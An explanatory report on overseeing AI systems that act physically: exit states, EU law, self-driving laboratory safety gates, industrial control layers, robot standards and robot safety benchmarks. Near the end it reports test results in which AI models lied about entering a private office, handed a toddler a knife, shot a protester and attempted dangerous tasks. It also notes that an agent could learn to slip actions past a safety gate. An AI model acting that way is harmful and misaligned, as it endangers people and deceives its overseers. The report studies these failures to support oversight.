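Even a well-judged plan may need to stop early, and stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. Suppose an aircraft accelerates at 2 metres per second squared along a 2,000-metre runway and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Above about 69 metres per second, it no longer has room to stop, so if an engine fails, the pilots should take off and then land. Crews calculate this speed before each take-off so they don't have to work it out in an emergency.

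In the reactor, a button that cut all power would stop the pump, the stirrer and the cooling together. If 10% of the charge were unreacted, the mixture could reach 72°C, which is safe. If half were unreacted, it could reach 120°C and decompose. The overseer therefore needs to approve a separate exit state for each phase:

| Phase | Exit state |
|---|---|
| Before dosing | Everything off |
| Dosing, reagents well mixed | Pump off; stirrer and cooling stay on until the reagent has reacted |
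| Dosing, stirrer has failed | Pump off; stirrer locked off until chemists decide how to deal with the unmixed reagents |
| Reaction finished, product still hot | Cooling stays on until the product is cold enough to store |

The plant must be able to hold an exit state for as long as necessary. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat just after shutdown, because its fuel remains radioactive. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling, and three melted down. Anyone who approves an exit state should ask what it needs to stay safe and how long those supplies would last.

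Restarting after a pause needs its own approval. At Griesheim, the disastrous step was switching the stirrer back on. A sensible rule lets anyone on the staff move the plant to its exit state, but requires someone to check what changed during the pause before it is restarted. The stop mechanism should also work without the AI system's cooperation. IMDA recommends running it separately, where the agent can't tamper with it.

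Some plans cannot safely be stopped quickly. People could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, but if they did so for decades and stopped suddenly, much of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two. To avoid this, they would have to reduce the spraying gradually. Approving the first year of such a plan could commit later generations to continuing it, and the overseer should count that commitment as a drawback of the plan.

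### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires several of these precautions for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

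These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity and water supply. For AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A machine whose control system learns or acts autonomously must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and releasing the stop button must not restart the machine. An outside body must assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions if their behaviour can evolve.

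Neither law requires an overseer to show that a request for approval arrives before the point of no return. An AI system that only writes recipes for a chemical plant may also fall outside both laws, because it is not a machine and its use is not clearly among those listed as high-risk. The plant would still have to obey ordinary safety law, but its managers would have to write their own rules for when the system must ask for approval.

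## Automated laboratories

Managers of automated laboratories already need such rules, because AI systems there choose and carry out experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines a *self-driving laboratory* as one that selects, runs and analyses physical experiments by itself within a set field. Jan Żytkow and colleagues first gave an AI system direct control of laboratory equipment in 1990. King's robot, Adam, later investigated what yeast genes do by choosing experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses. Recent laboratories use language models as planners, which lets them attempt experiments that no engineer programmed and nobody has checked in advance.

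### From a request to a moving pump

Ren, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PUDA*, describe a control system of that name for such laboratories. Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent which concentration of a salt solution conducts electricity best. The request then becomes physical action in six steps:

1. The agent looks up which instruments are available and which commands each one accepts.
2. It writes a protocol, an ordered list of commands with quantities.
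3. A program checks the protocol.
4. Each command goes to a *driver*, a small program that operates one instrument and translates the command into that instrument's own signals.
5. The instrument returns readings and error messages, which the system stores alongside the command.
6. The agent reads the results and writes the next protocol.

A person can approve the protocol before the instrument drivers receive it, stop the run while it is under way, or read the results before the agent plans again. Only the approval is certain to come before an irreversible step.

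*Safe-SDL*, a proposed safety design for these laboratories, describes six levels of autonomy. At level 0, the AI system only advises. People approve every step at level 1, watch continuously at level 2, stand by at level 3 and check periodically at level 4. Level 5 needs no people, which the paper describes as out of reach for now. Under this design, a laboratory should move from level 2 to level 3 only after, typically, hundreds of successful runs, and should drop back automatically after an incident. However, hundreds of successful runs are weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents.

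### What these laboratories have done

Automated laboratories can work quickly. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to find a better catalyst. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists later argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none was new.

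The most detailed account from 2026 comes from Google. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, gave AI agents a pipetting robot, cameras and a digital twin called VERID. All three tasks used only food dye and water:

| Task | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Dilute dyes by half, step after step | Noticed that the results were wrong and blamed poor mixing | Found the physical causes on video |
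| Bring dye stocks to a set strength | Planned the work and traced a measurement error | Chose which limitations to accept |
| Identify unknown dye mixtures | Designed experiments and recorded lessons for the next attempt | Set the task and the budget |

In the first task, each step should have halved the concentration, but for three of the four dyes it reduced it by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. Such errors compound, so after ten steps at a factor of 1.45, a solution would be about 25 times stronger than intended. The operator saw that dense dye was settling in the wells and that some pipette tips were pressing against the bottom. After the agent raised the tips and changed how it mixed, the average factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

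In the third task, an agent that inherited an earlier agent's lessons had an error score of 58 when it could run several rounds of experiments, compared with 307 for its predecessor. When allowed only one round, it did slightly worse than its predecessor. These are advances in running experiments without help, but tests with dye and water can't show whether the agents would handle dangerous chemicals safely.

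### A hazardous request, step by step

*Safe-SDL* treats each physical operation like a database transaction, which either finishes properly or does not take effect. In its main example, an AI system wants to finish a reaction quickly by injecting all the catalyst at once:

1. **Create.** The AI system submits the request, and the controller logs it with the reasoning behind it.
2. **Read and lock.** The controller records the current sensor readings and reserves the equipment, so that no other job can use it.
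3. **Simulate.** A digital twin predicts that the mixture would reach 300°C.
4. **Test.** A program compares the whole predicted path with the limits and rejects the request. The AI system then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.
5. **Execute.** The instruments carry out the new request. The controller aborts it if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
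6. **Confirm.** The controller checks that the final state matches the target and releases the equipment.

The paper presents this as a documented case but gives no site, date or measured temperatures. The rest of the paper describes a design and reports no measurements of how well the sequence works.

The test of the revised plan should also include a cooling failure at every stage of the 30 minutes. The reaction does not use up the catalyst, so if all the reagents are already in the vessel, a tenth of the catalyst may eventually release all the heat, just more slowly. Stopping the pump after three minutes would therefore give less protection than if the pump were adding a reagent.

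### What "rollback" can mean

If an operation fails, *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" but doesn't define it. A database rolls back by restoring the old values. A laboratory can do this only in the early stages:

| When the operation stops | What the laboratory can still do |
|---|---|
| Before any command reaches an instrument | Cancel the request |
| After an arm or valve has moved | Move it back, if that is safe |
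| After reagents have mixed | Cool, dilute or neutralise the mixture and treat it as waste |
| After a gas or organism has escaped | Contain what remains and warn people |

Once reagents have mixed, "rollback" means taking a further action to limit the harm, and someone has to plan and prepare that action before the mixing starts. If the emergency procedure is to add 300 ml of cold water, for example, a one-litre vessel that already holds 900 ml doesn't have room for it. The step that locks the reactor should therefore also reserve the water and 300 ml of free space in the vessel.

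Repeating a failed command can also be dangerous. If a pump receives a command to dispense 5 ml and its reply gets lost, the controller has no confirmation that the liquid is in the vessel. Sending the command again could double the dose. A command to turn a valve to position 5 is safe to repeat, because the valve ends up in the same place. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that uses its log and the recorded state of the laboratory to decide whether to retry, compensate or call a person. In the pump's case, the controller could weigh the vessel before deciding.

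Google's laboratory provides some evidence that saved records help an agent recover from interruptions. A communication failure interrupted one run while the robot was diluting the fourth dye, and the agent resumed there without repeating the first three. Dye doesn't change much during a pause, but a half-finished reaction might, so the controller would have to measure the mixture again before continuing.

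### Three ways to check a command

PUDA relies mainly on its drivers, which the agent can't rewrite during an experiment. Engineers review every command that an instrument will accept. Before running a command, PUDA checks that it exists and that its quantities have the right type and fall within the allowed range. Human approval is optional. Ren and colleagues say PUDA doesn't certify that the chemistry is safe. They report using it in several kinds of laboratory work but give no measured results.

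The gate in *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also tracks how far the experiment has got. It checks whether a command is well formed, fits the current stage of the procedure and is physically feasible. For example, it won't let a robot arm pick up the pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube.

Experiment-as-Code checks an experiment for impossible quantities or steps in the wrong order before it starts, then checks conditions that can change as it runs. For example, a heater may go to 80°C only if it is free, properly calibrated and within its safe range. Yang and colleagues also point out that instruments differ in their built-in protections. Many centrifuges won't spin with the lid open, whatever command the software sends, while some incubators only raise an alarm and leave the response to the software.

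Suppose an earlier job left a vessel half full of a solvent that boils at 65°C, and the agent asks to heat the vessel to 80°C. PUDA would allow this if 80°C is within the heater's range. LabEvolver or Experiment-as-Code could block it, but only if the system has recorded the vessel's contents and someone has written a rule about boiling points.

Yang and colleagues tried their system in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan, where it measured the conductivity of lithium sulphate solutions at six concentrations. Conductivity was highest at 2.15 moles per kilogram of solvent, in line with earlier studies. The researchers specified the experiment themselves and did not measure safety, so the run shows only that the system works.

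Wang and colleagues did count blocked actions. Their robot had to bring a solution to pH 5, with and without a memory of earlier experiments. It succeeded in all six of these cases:

| Language model | Actions blocked without memory | Actions blocked with memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 |

Memory clearly reduced wasted attempts, but this doesn't prove that the robot became safer, because the gate counts only the actions it detects as wrong. The memory includes reasons for past rejections, so an agent could also learn to propose dangerous actions that the gate wouldn't detect. The researchers acknowledge that relying on human-written safety rules may limit how well the system copes with new kinds of failure.

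In Google's second task, VERID's simulator stopped the robot from lowering eight pipette tips into a trough because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is only 71.2 mm long. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead, which caused a problem that the simulator didn't model. A film of concentrated dye stuck to the insides of those tips and later washed into the samples, adding 4.9 microlitres to each 12-microlitre dose. The dry eighth tip was delivering the right amount, but it looked faulty because its samples were weaker than the others. The agent found the cause by leaving a different tip dry and seeing that tip's samples become the weaker ones. With a toxic or reactive liquid, a 41% overdose might have done harm before anyone could run that test.

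None of the papers reports what share of hazardous requests these systems let through, which is what an overseer would most like to know. *Safe-SDL* recommends measuring the share of safe operations that a laboratory wrongly blocks, but not the share of hazardous ones that it wrongly allows. A laboratory could estimate the share wrongly allowed by submitting hazardous requests to the gate with the instruments disconnected.

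### Whether the AI system recognises hazards

The gates would matter less if the AI system reliably noticed hazards itself. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests this with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, based on US workplace safety rules. In the scenarios, models have to identify hidden dangers and respond to difficult situations. All 19 models made mistakes and adapted poorly to complex scenarios. Extra training helped the smaller models substantially, but other advanced methods helped surprisingly little. The researchers recommend using the best models only under human oversight.

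A written question often reveals that there is something to notice. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses images from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. It has 164 tasks and 1,439 questions. In the two most dangerous categories, the right response is to stop and raise an alarm or to refuse the task.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Two most dangerous categories |
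|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 77.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 72.1% |

Performance fell sharply when the models had to find the hazard themselves instead of choosing from a list. An overseer who relied on multiple-choice results would therefore overestimate how safely a model would act. All three models have successors, which may do better.

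*Labference* (2026) tests whether a robot responds to what has already happened. In its simulated weighing task, the robot must add one of four weights to a balance that already holds a sample to reach a target. Two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, chose the right weight in 20% and 18% of 50 trials each, no better than picking at random. When the balance read 170 g and the target was 180 g, one model successfully moved the 100 g weight onto the balance. If the weights had been portions of a reagent, the robot would have added ten times the 10 g needed.

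A system controlled by a GPT model chose correctly in all ten of its trials and completed eight. But it computed for about 30 minutes for every 50 seconds of movement, and the simulation was paused while it did. In a real reactor, a pump adding a reagent at a steady rate over two hours would add a quarter of it during those 30 minutes.

### What the checks miss

Some failures have already happened in automated laboratories. *Safe-SDL* lists reactions that overwhelmed their cooling, robot collisions, mix-ups of materials and lapses in biological containment. It gives no sites, dates or totals, so readers can't tell from the list how often these failures occur. The paper suggests an international reporting system like those in aviation and nuclear power.

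Steps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If a driver allows at most 10 ml per command, 30 commands can still add 300 ml. One experiment might rinse bleach into a shared waste bottle and another might rinse acid into it, which would release chlorine gas even though each experiment could pass every check on its own reactor. A laboratory needs a running record of what is in every container, including the waste, and should check each addition against that record.

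Even with a complete record, overseers need rules about which substances react. Fifty reagents can form 1,225 pairs, which chemists might manage to review, but 19,600 groups of three. The order of mixing and the temperature multiply the possibilities. Someone could also split a dangerous procedure between two laboratories so that neither laboratory's record contains all of it.

Products can become dangerous after the controller has confirmed that a job succeeded and marked it as complete. Some common solvents, such as diethyl ether, slowly form explosive peroxides in contact with air, so a bottle that passes inspection today may be unsafe in a year. The controller could keep such a job open until someone has retested or discarded the bottle.

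The confirmation can also be wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an AI-directed synthesis made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The instrument identifies molecules by mass and couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. This ruined the experiment but hurt nobody. Adding a different kind of measurement reduced the risk of a repeat. But for a new compound, there may be no quick measurement that reveals long-term toxicity, and the compound won't be on any list of known poisons. It is safest to handle it as toxic until somebody has tested it.

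Living material causes a further problem because it multiplies. VERID's simulator tracks how much liquid moves from one container to another, and the volumes can be exactly right while the number of bacteria in the liquid grows. If a laboratory detects contamination by growing samples for 24 hours, bacteria that double every hour could, with enough nutrients, reach almost 17 million times their original number before the result arrives.

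Filters, air pressure that keeps germs inside, and cleaning between operations help prevent an escape. *Safe-SDL* would also suspend work when monitors detect contamination, but that can't recover germs that have already escaped. Delley and colleagues propose screening all DNA synthesis requests for dangerous sequences but haven't built this into their system. For early experiments, a laboratory can choose strains that can't grow outside it, so that safety depends less on noticing an escape in time.

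## Industrial plants and robots

In a large chemical plant, the program that chooses an action is usually separate from whatever decides if the action is safe. There are several layers between an AI system's recommendation and the valve it would move, and most of them are older than the AI.

### From a recommendation to a valve

If an AI system recommended adding reagent faster to the reactor described earlier, these layers would typically stand between it and an accident:

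1. A program rejects any dosing rate outside the range that engineers have set.
2. An ordinary controller takes an accepted rate as its target. It repeatedly compares the target with the measured flow and moves the valve to close the gap.
3. If a reading drifts too far, an alarm calls an operator.
4. A separate safety system, with its own sensors, computer and valves, stops the pump when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. The AI system can't overrule it.
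5. A relief valve opens mechanically if the pressure gets too high.

Engineers estimate the accident rate by multiplying each layer's chance of failure. The ordinary controller doesn't count here, because it carries out bad targets as faithfully as good ones. Here is the calculation with invented figures, for an AI system that recommends a dangerous rate once a month:

| Layer | Chance that it fails | Dangerous recommendations that still get through |
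|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 1 in 10 | 1.2 a year |
| Alarm and operator | 1 in 10 | One in 8 years |
| Safety system | 1 in 100 | One in 830 years |
| Relief valve | 1 in 100 | One in 83,000 years |

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the safety system shared a thermometer that was wrong 1% of the time, accidents would be about 11 times as frequent, so the safety system has its own sensors. Those sensors also have to measure the right thing, since a temperature limit would do nothing about the stalled reactor.

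An AI system can make accidents more likely without weakening any layer of protection. The most profitable settings often lie close to a limit, so a system that optimizes for profit will tend to run the plant there. A safety system that fails once in 100 uses will fail about once a century if the plant needs it once a year, but about once every eight years if the plant needs it every month. Managers should therefore treat each automatic shutdown as a near miss, even if nothing was damaged.

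### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google began using an AI system to recommend settings for cooling its data centres. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let a later version control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes this version. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict the effects of possible actions, and picks the actions that should use the least energy within its safety limits.

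The design has eight safety mechanisms, one of which discards any action whose benefit the system can't predict with confidence. The system has billions of possible actions to search, and this mechanism helps to exclude those that look good only because the networks' predictions are wrong. It can't exclude an action when the networks make a wrong prediction with high confidence.

Google therefore checks the chosen actions twice, first against a list of limits that the operators wrote and then, at the data centre, against the local control system's limits. If the AI system breaks a limit anyway, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

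The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Google could probably have saved more, but it deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range. Limits like these still let people benefit from ideas they hadn't thought of. For example, the system surprised its operators by using winter weather to make the water colder than usual.

The figures are Google's own. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the checks blocked an action or how often operators took over, which would be better evidence of safety than the energy savings. Cooling is also a relatively easy place to start because mistakes can be caught and corrected quickly. The system makes 288 rounds of decisions a day, and an overheating server is soon noticed.

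### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from butadiene, which it purifies in a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, conventional controllers couldn't run the column by themselves. The product and a by-product boil at similar temperatures, and the supply of waste heat that warms the column varies, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes.

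ENEOS and the control company Yokogawa gave this job to a reinforcement-learning system in stages, which a company manager described in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*:

| Stage | Duration | Who set the valves |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a simulator built from plant data | About 30 trials | Nobody |
| Operators enter the recommendations they accept | Six months | Operators |
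| First continuous run | 35 days | AI system |
| Test through all seasons, including the first run | Almost a year | AI system |
| All operation so far, including routine use | More than four years | AI system |

The companies had decided beforehand that the first run had to last at least 30 days to count as a success. It ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022 without an operator taking over or any product failing its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system then coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year, and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023.

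Operators can switch the system off, and the plant kept its alarms and automatic shutdowns. The manager said that the model "was never the only safety barrier". Keeping these safeguards was wise, because even four years without a problem caused by the model shows only, with 95% confidence, that such problems happen no more than about once every 16 months on average.

All these accounts come from the companies involved or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The operators had done the same job by hand for years, so during the six months of review they could compare each recommendation with what they would have done. Many overseers lack that advantage, and operators of a process nobody had ever run couldn't make the comparison at all.

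### Power grids and nuclear plants

Yokogawa announced in 2025 that several of its AI agents were controlling part of a Saudi Aramco gas plant. Operators of power grids and nuclear plants have mostly kept AI further from the controls. Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, use a generative AI tool to search technical documents. PJM, the largest US grid operator, is working with Google to process applications from new power stations faster. California's grid operator announced a trial of software that summarises notes about planned outages.

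In these uses, an AI system's mistake can affect the equipment only if a person acts on it. But that can delay the discovery of a mistake without making it less harmful. If a search tool misses a document that requires engineers to replace a seal after ten years, they may learn of the omission only when the seal leaks.

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), have recommended similar caution. Their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance places predictive models close to the machinery, where they might detect a failing pump, and language models mainly in the business offices. Language models can invent plausible but false information, so the agencies write that these models "almost certainly should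 not be used to make safety decisions".

Under the guidance, operators should also limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, test the AI system away from production first, and keep staff able to run the plant by hand. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in, because the system can't move valves it isn't connected to.

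The guidance from CISA and the other agencies is voluntary and does not specify how closely a person has to be involved. The AI systems at Google and ENEOS act by themselves. People can switch them off, but that works only if someone has a reason to do so in time.

### Damage within every limit

Most safety systems compare current readings with fixed limits, so they can miss damage that builds up while every reading is normal. Butadiene, for example, can form a hard solid called popcorn polymer, which keeps growing once it starts. At a TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, a pump was out of service for months in 2019, leaving a length of pipe with no flow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that polymer grew there until the pipe burst, and the escaping butadiene exploded. No limit on the temperature or flow in the rest of the plant would have stopped the growth.

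Metal fatigue builds up in a similar way. Engineers estimate it with Miner's rule:

damage = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of stress cycles of one size that a part has gone through, and N₁ is the number that would break it. Engineers expect the part to fail when the total reaches 1. If a welded joint can survive a million temperature swings of 10°C, and operators cause one every 15 minutes, it will last about 29 years. An AI controller might limit the swings to 5°C but cause one every minute. It would look like an improvement on the control room's screens because the temperature would be steadier. If the number of swings the joint survives is inversely proportional to the cube of their size, it can survive eight million of the smaller ones, but it will go through that many in about 15 years.

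With fouling, the better the controller, the better it hides the problem. In the reactor, deposits on the jacket might reduce its cooling by 2% a month. If the jacket starts at 40°C and the plant can't cool it below 20°C, the controller can compensate for nearly three years:

| Month | Mixture | Jacket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60°C | 40°C |
| 12 | 60°C | 35°C |
| 24 | 60°C | 28°C |
| 34 | 60°C | 20°C |

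After that, the controller has no cooling left to add. Someone monitoring only the mixture would see nothing wrong until the last month, although the trend would be visible in the jacket in the first year. Overseers should therefore track how much of its available capacity a controller is using as well as how well it is performing. This is especially important for a learned controller, because its ability to cope with changing conditions, which Yokogawa advertises as a strength, also helps to mask gradual decline.

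The safety layers decay too. If a relief valve sticks about once in 50 years and only a test reveals it, the average chance that it is stuck when needed is roughly

failure rate × time between tests / 2.

The chance that the valve fails when needed is 1% with yearly tests and 4% with tests every four years. A plant that runs more smoothly under AI control might postpone the maintenance shutdowns in which staff test such valves. The savings would appear immediately, but the extra risk would go unnoticed until the valve was needed.

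Plants can turn some slow harms into ordinary limits by giving each part a damage budget. If the welded joint had to last 25 years, for example, the control system could track its fatigue and allow it to use no more than 4% of its fatigue life each year. An AI system that used up the year's budget by September would have to make fewer adjustments until January. Popcorn polymer is harder to budget for because nothing measures it in a blocked pipe, so somebody has to know that stagnant butadiene is dangerous and flush the pipe.

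### How a robot's plan becomes movement

Robots have similar layers, but they act in fractions of a second. If someone asks a robot arm to hand over a tool, a foundation model uses the camera images and the request to select what to pick up. A motion planner computes a path for the joints and rejects any that leads out of reach or through a known obstacle. A joint controller, running hundreds of times a second, limits speed and force. A separate safety controller stops the arm if a measurement exceeds its limit.

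Zheng and colleagues would confine foundation models to the first of these jobs, so that ordinary software could check the models' decisions before anything moved. Many recent robots combine the first two jobs in a model that turns images directly into a short sequence of movements, so there is less to check besides the movements themselves.

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the gripper, the objects the robot handles and the space around it. The company that installs the robot must assess the risks of the intended task and of foreseeable misuse. The revision sets clearer requirements for the reliability of safety functions, adds cybersecurity, and includes rules, previously in a separate document, for robots that work near people without a fence.

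One way to protect people near a robot is to keep it far enough away to stop in time. The minimum distance is roughly

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance.

A robot moving at 1 metre per second might take 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the two need 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres between them, plus an allowance for sensor errors.

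The other way is to allow contact but limit its force. A simple model treats the body as a spring of stiffness k, and gives the peak force of a collision at speed v as

F = v√(mk),

where m combines the masses of the robot and the body part as m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, a body of 40 kg, a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 280 newtons, the highest safe speed is 0.63 metres per second. If the arm picks up a 5 kg part, the limit drops to 0.54.

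These calculations assume a blunt collision. A robot holding a knife can kill at a speed and force that would be harmless with an empty gripper, and bleach poured into ammonia releases toxic gas however gently the robot pours it. Under the standard, the installer assesses the tool and the objects for such hazards, which works when a robot welds the same car door all day. If a foundation model controls the robot and it can pick up whatever is on the table, the installer can't assess every object in advance, so safety depends partly on whether the model recognises the danger.

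### Whether models recognise physical danger

Google DeepMind's 2025 ASIMOV benchmarks test this with questions based partly on real injury reports. The second version also uses images and videos of safe scenes that turn dangerous. But a model that answers such questions well may still act badly. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when given the situations as text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

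In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. An overseer should therefore not rely on a robot's own account of where it went when a door sensor could show this. The researchers chose situations likely to cause failures, so this rate doesn't predict how often robots would fail in ordinary homes.

RoboHarm, which the testing organisation Robocurve published in September 2026, used real robot arms and openly dangerous requests. Three models each had 20 attempts at each of five tasks. According to 爱范儿's Chinese news report *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), the tasks were to stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed gas on a stove, push a screwdriver into a toaster, drop a power bank into a pot of water, and mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas.

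| Model | Refused | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | Attempted 97%, completing 62% of those attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20% | Attempted 80%, with a completion rate of 34% |
| MolmoAct2 | 0% | Completed 6% of trials |

The 97% in the headline of *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) therefore applies only to Astra. MolmoAct2, a model built for robots, did the least harm because it was clumsy, and that protection will disappear as such models improve. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that 20 of the 22 refusals came from one model, Fable, refusing one task. Fable refused that task every time and never refused the other four, so testing a model on one hazard does little to predict how it will handle another.

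RoboHarm has only five tasks, too few to estimate how often models would obey dangerous requests in general. The requests also came from the user, whereas most of the plans an overseer has to approve involve hazards that nobody asked for. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested a situation closer to that. A simulated robot's only task was to deliver a package, but it also had a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. Newer models may be safer, but leaving out the gun would have prevented shootings with any of the models.

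Another option is to check the robot's decisions at several points. *LEASH* (2026) describes gates that review the task, each action and each operation that can't be undone. The thresholds are 0.5 for tasks and actions and 0.3 for irreversible operations, which presumably means that less suspicion is enough to stop an irreversible one. If the gate's score is an accurate probability of harm, the best threshold is

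cost of a needless stop / (cost of a needless stop + cost of the harm).

A threshold of 0.3 is right if the harm costs only about 2.3 times as much as a needless stop. If a needless stop costs £10 and the harm costs £10,000, the threshold should be about 0.001. Few models can estimate probabilities that small, so it may be safer to require a person's approval for such operations.

The benchmark in *LEASH* counts a run as harmful if the robot tries to grasp a dangerous object, even if it then stops. Its harm rates are therefore higher than the rates of actual damage, but counting near misses is appropriate when the harm would be irreversible.

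Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that when a robot learns from its own practice, developers can restore an earlier version of its software but not a damaged object. The robot's grippers also wear and its sensors drift as it practises. If the program that scores its attempts misses some kind of failure, training can reinforce that failure. For example, a robot that gets credit for every object it lifts might learn to grip so hard that it cracks some of them.

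### Waymo's retreat from the freeway

Driverless cars provide by far the largest record of AI systems operating among the public. Waymo has expanded one city at a time, usually carrying its own employees before the public. It began offering the public freeway rides only in late 2025, after years on city streets. The company reports far fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had.

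On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

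The closure doesn't contradict the good record, because a rare situation barely affects an average over every mile driven. Deaths are also so rare that a reliable comparison takes a long time. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do better would take about 250 million miles without a death. Several cars also made the same mistake, which is to be expected when they all run the same software.

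Still, the retreat came before anyone was hurt, and driving makes such corrections unusually easy. Passengers, police and other drivers can see at once when a car is in the wrong place. Each mistake can harm only a limited number of people, and the car's performance can be compared with that of human drivers. A car whose software can't handle a situation can usually stop safely on a city street, but less reliably on a freeway, which is a good reason to withdraw from freeways first.

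The number of repetitions matters most. At half a million rides a week, a fault that appears once in 100,000 rides will appear about five times in the first week. In a plant that makes three batches a week, a fault that appears once in 100,000 batches will take about 640 years to appear. A company with 100 such plants could share reports of near misses and cut this to about six years. But sharing reports doesn't make delayed damage appear sooner. If a recipe takes ten years to corrode through a reactor wall and all 100 plants adopt it together, all 100 walls will be nearly gone when the first one leaks.
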